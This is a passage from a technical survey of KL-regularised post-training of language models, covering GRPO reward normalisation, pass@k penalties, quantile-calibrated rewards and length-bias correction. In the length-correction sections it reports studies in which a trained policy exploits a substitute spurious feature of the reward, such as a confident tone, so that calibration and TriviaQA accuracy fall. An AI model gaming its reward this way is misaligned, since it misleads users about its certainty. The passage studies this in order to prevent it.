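and raises the probability of responses with positive advantages. As we saw, this removes the scale of the rewards at each prompt as well as their level. GRPO doesn't divide the penalty by the standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty differs between prompts.

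Vojnovic and Yun show that, with very large groups, training ends at the same policy as it would if the division were removed and the penalty coefficient were βσ instead of β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under that final policy. The table shows the result for a prompt with two answers that are equally likely under π_ref, with β = 1 and the forward KL penalty that GRPO in effect applies.

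| Reward gap | Better answer, without division | Better answer, with division | Effective coefficient βσ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 85% | 0.035 |
| 1 | 71% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 95% | 85% | 3.5 |

After the division, a gap of 0.1 between two nearly identical answers moves the policy as far as a gap of 10. If small gaps are mostly reward model errors, the division magnifies those errors.

The standard deviation also falls as the policy concentrates on one answer, which weakens the penalty further. Vojnovic and Yun prove that, with two answers and very large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero reference probability. A popular software library sets β to 0.04 by default, which gives a lower limit of 99.8 per cent. In practice, an answer too rare to appear in any group would never gain probability this way.

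Replacing GRPO's penalty with an exact reverse KL penalty would keep every response's probability above zero if GRPO did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Because of that division, the normalised gap between rewards grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks, so a response's probability can still fall to zero. When two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the only stationary policy for β below about 1.5 is to always give the better answer. At β = 2, two other stationary policies exist, which give the better answer 76.5 and 98.6 per cent of the time, but repeated updates move away from the 98.6 per cent policy.

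If a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that GRPO then in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 1 or 99 per cent. Normalisation therefore gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always or almost never solves.

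*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) measures the same effect by the distance between the optimum and the starting policy. For large β and a reverse KL penalty, the KL divergence between them is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with the raw reward, where p is the starting pass rate. Dividing the reward by its initial standard deviation makes the divergence about 1/(2β²) for every prompt. The approximation is poor for very low pass rates. It also assumes a fixed standard deviation, whereas GRPO recalculates the standard deviation throughout training.

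Dividing the reward by a single standard deviation for all prompts is a much milder change than dividing by a separate one for each prompt, because it changes the effective β by the same proportion everywhere. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares the two and notes that only the per-prompt factor adapts to each prompt. If the developer recalculates the global factor from each batch, as PPO implementations often do, the effective β also drifts during training. In the running example, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 1.14 under π_ref to 0.52 under π*.

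Whether the developer subtracts the KL penalty before or after normalising also matters. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* warns that including the penalty in the reward before normalisation weights it by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which varies between prompts. This is a mistake if the goal is to maximise 2 arcsin √p minus an ordinary KL penalty. It is an advantage for the standard objective, because the division scales the reward and the penalty equally. The optimum at each prompt is then the same as without normalisation, and only the speed of learning differs. A network that shares parameters between prompts would still make different trade-offs between prompts than it would without normalisation.

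### Setting the penalty by difficulty

A penalty that varies by prompt can also be a deliberate choice. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They prove that maximising pass@k with a reverse KL penalty gives the same policy as maximising the ordinary success rate with the coefficient

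β_eff(x) = β/(k(1 − p*(x))^(k−1)),

where p*(x) is the success rate of the optimal policy at prompt x. The developer can estimate the reference model's success rate from samples, solve a single equation for p*(x), and then train with an ordinary algorithm.

Suppose β = 0.5 and k = 4. If the reference model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, optimising for pass@4 raises the success rate to 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under the ordinary objective. If the rate starts at 90 per cent, pass@4 training barely changes it, while the ordinary objective raises it to 98.5 per cent. Unlike GRPO's normalisation, pass@4 training applies extra optimisation pressure only to hard problems.

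The edit would mislead anyone who later tried to recover the reward. The true reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is 1 for both problems, but if β is assumed to be 0.5 at every prompt, the log-ratio formula gives a gap of 1.73 for the hard problem and 0.004 for the easy one.

### Replacing rewards with quantiles

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each reward with the response's chance of beating a random response from π_ref:

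C(x,y) = P(r(x,y') < r(x,y)) + ½ P(r(x,y') = r(x,y)), where y' comes from π_ref.

They call this step calibration, which here does not mean matching predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. In the running example, A beats B and C and ties with itself, so its calibrated reward is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. B's is 0.35 and C's is 0.10. Any reward with the same ranking gives the same three numbers, so calibration removes the effect of every increasing transformation of the reward, even one that differs between prompts.

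The calibrated gap between two neighbouring responses in the ranking is half the sum of their reference probabilities, which is 0.4 between A and B and 0.25 between B and C. In the original reward, the gap between B and C was the larger one. The gaps now depend on how often the reference model produces the two responses, and no longer on how far apart their original rewards were.

With β = 1, the calibrated rewards give the policy (0.621, 0.250, 0.130), mainly because they span a smaller range. Lowering β to 0.25 gives (0.869, 0.105, 0.026), which is only 0.02 below the best possible score on the original objective. But if C's true reward were −20 instead of −2, the calibrated policy would still give C 2.6 per cent of the time, and the shortfall would be 0.47. A developer who wants to keep disastrous answers extremely rare therefore needs to know how large the gaps between rewards are.

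Losing the sizes of the gaps between rewards matters less if the goal is to win comparisons. A policy's average calibrated reward is its win rate against π_ref, as judged by the reward model. Balashankar and colleagues point out that training on calibrated rewards is therefore exactly optimal for this win rate minus a KL penalty. The gap sizes are also the least reliable part of a reward learned from comparisons.

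Calibration also makes β easier to interpret. If ties are negligible, calibrated rewards under π_ref are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every prompt. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then has a win rate of 90 per cent over π_ref and a KL divergence of 1.3 from it, whatever the prompt. No density ratio can exceed about 10, so a heavy-tailed reward can't produce the extreme behaviour that raw scores allow. As with GRPO, the drawback is that the policy moves just as far from π_ref at a prompt where all the answers are about equally good.

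Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the even spread to calculate the normaliser that DPO has to cancel. For the quantile reward,

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

at every prompt. They can therefore train on individual scored responses instead of pairs, by making β log ρ match the quantile minus β log Z. For comparison, they estimate that finding Z by sampling would take about 10⁴⁰ responses if rewards followed a standard normal distribution and β were 0.1.

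On a set of LeetCode programming problems, their method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average share of tests passed from 20.9 to 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 for DPO and 22.3 for SimPO. Estimating the quantiles from more reference responses improved the results. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the gaps, because DPO also discards them and uses only the ranking of each pair. REBEL, which fits differences in raw reward, reached 26.1 per cent, but it differs from their method in other ways too.

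Developers can apply a further function to the quantile to suit how they will use the model. For example, if they train on the quantile's logarithm with β = 1/(n − 1), the optimal policy is exactly the best-of-n distribution when no two responses tie. Balashankar and colleagues chose such functions for models used with best-of-n selection or attacked by repeated jailbreak attempts, and report win rates 3 to 8 per cent better than those of existing methods. But a fixed function of the quantile gives every prompt the same distribution of rewards, so it can't restore reward gaps that differed between prompts.

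### Removing the effect of length

Reward models often favour long responses. Developers commonly correct for this by estimating how much length affects the score and subtracting that effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) warns that a policy trained on the corrected reward may exploit another unwanted feature instead, such as a confident tone.

Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither the comparisons between responses nor the KL-regularised policy, though rescaling the reward does change the policy. Preference data may also fail to separate a spurious feature from a relevant one, which the prompt-only shift alone doesn't explain. Suppose every longer response in the data has 100 more tokens and one more correct fact than its rival. The data then determine only the combined value of the two differences, and more data of the same kind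 wouldn't separate them. The value of each difference is therefore not identifiable, but this does harm only if the trained policy finds responses that have the extra length without the extra facts.

Their basic measure of reliance is the set of coefficients g in the linear combination of features that best predicts the reward over an audit dataset. With a single feature φ, such as length, it is

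g = E[φr]/E[φ²].

Suppose two responses to one prompt have lengths of 1 and 2, in hundreds of tokens, and two responses to another have lengths of 3 and 4. If the reward is half the length, g is 0.5. Subtracting 2 from both rewards at the second prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged but reduces g to 0.03, because long responses no longer have high scores overall. Subtracting 3 instead makes g −0.2, so a developer who used g to try to remove the dependence on length would increase the reward for length.

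The correction therefore treats equivalent reward models differently. With g = 0.5, it removes the preference for length, and two equally likely responses stay equally likely. With g = 0.03, it leaves a gap of 0.47 in favour of the longer response, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives that response 99 per cent of the time. This failure comes only from the undetermined level of the reward, since the responses and the policy are the same in both cases.

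Lamparth and colleagues repair the measure by subtracting each prompt's average from both the feature and the reward:

g_cent = E[(φ − φ̄)(r − r̄)]/E[(φ − φ̄)²],

where a bar denotes the average at the prompt. A prompt-only shift changes r and r̄ equally, so it cancels. In the example, g_cent is 0.5 for all three versions of the reward. Subtracting g_cent·φ from equivalent rewards gives equivalent results.

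The difference between pooled and within-prompt measures also appears in real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward and length. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Only the within-prompt correlation affects best-of-n selection, and after the correction it was negative for all four of the stronger models and larger in size than before for three of them.

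Centring doesn't fix the scale. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, and can increase it if the feature was offsetting others. In one of the paper's examples, the correction raises the root-mean-square reward by 26 per cent, which strengthens training on the remaining features as much as lowering β by 21 per cent would. A change of scale doesn't affect ranking accuracy, so the paper recommends reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction.

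### What audit scores cannot distinguish

A correction to a learned reward can score the same on an audit dataset and still have very different effects on the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit data, the features are independent and standard normal.

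The proof compares four reference policies. Each feature again has mean 0 and variance 1, but length may correlate with the other two. If the features have covariance matrix Σ under π_ref and the reward has weights c, the optimal policy has average features Σc/β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −ρ₁₂/β and average quality by −ρ₁₃/β, where ρ₁₂ and ρ₁₃ are the correlations of length with confidence and quality. The table uses β = 1.

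| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | The paper's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data and both versions of the reward are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is also the same, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every audited response.

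The failure in this theorem comes from distribution shift, not from non-identifiability. Even an evaluator who knows the reward perfectly lacks information about what the trained policy will produce. If the audit responses came from π_ref and the evaluator knew β, the evaluator could estimate the outcome by reweighting the responses by exp(r/β). Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that π_ref rarely gives.

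The definition of substitution counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In the table, confidence falls because it was rising along with length, and most developers would welcome that. If ρ₁₂ were negative, confidence would rise instead, which is more worrying.

A companion theorem shows that, to assign the right label, it is enough to measure the true reward and the other spurious features under the policies trained before and after the correction. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but the practical advice is useful. None of the 30 published studies the paper surveys reports all these measurements.

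### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four random seeds for each value. Each run lasted 600 steps with a nominal β of 0.02. The table shows how the averages changed as λ increased from 0 to 8.

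| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the deterioration.

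This is a clear case of a correction that achieves its stated aim but does damage elsewhere. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which the policy switches from gaining reward through length to gaining it through confidence. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model's scores did not depend on confidence. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help separate the two explanations.

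Non-identifiability doesn't explain the result either, because the developers chose the penalty and knew its exact size. They could have calculated the corrected reward of any response in advance, but not which responses the model would learn to give.
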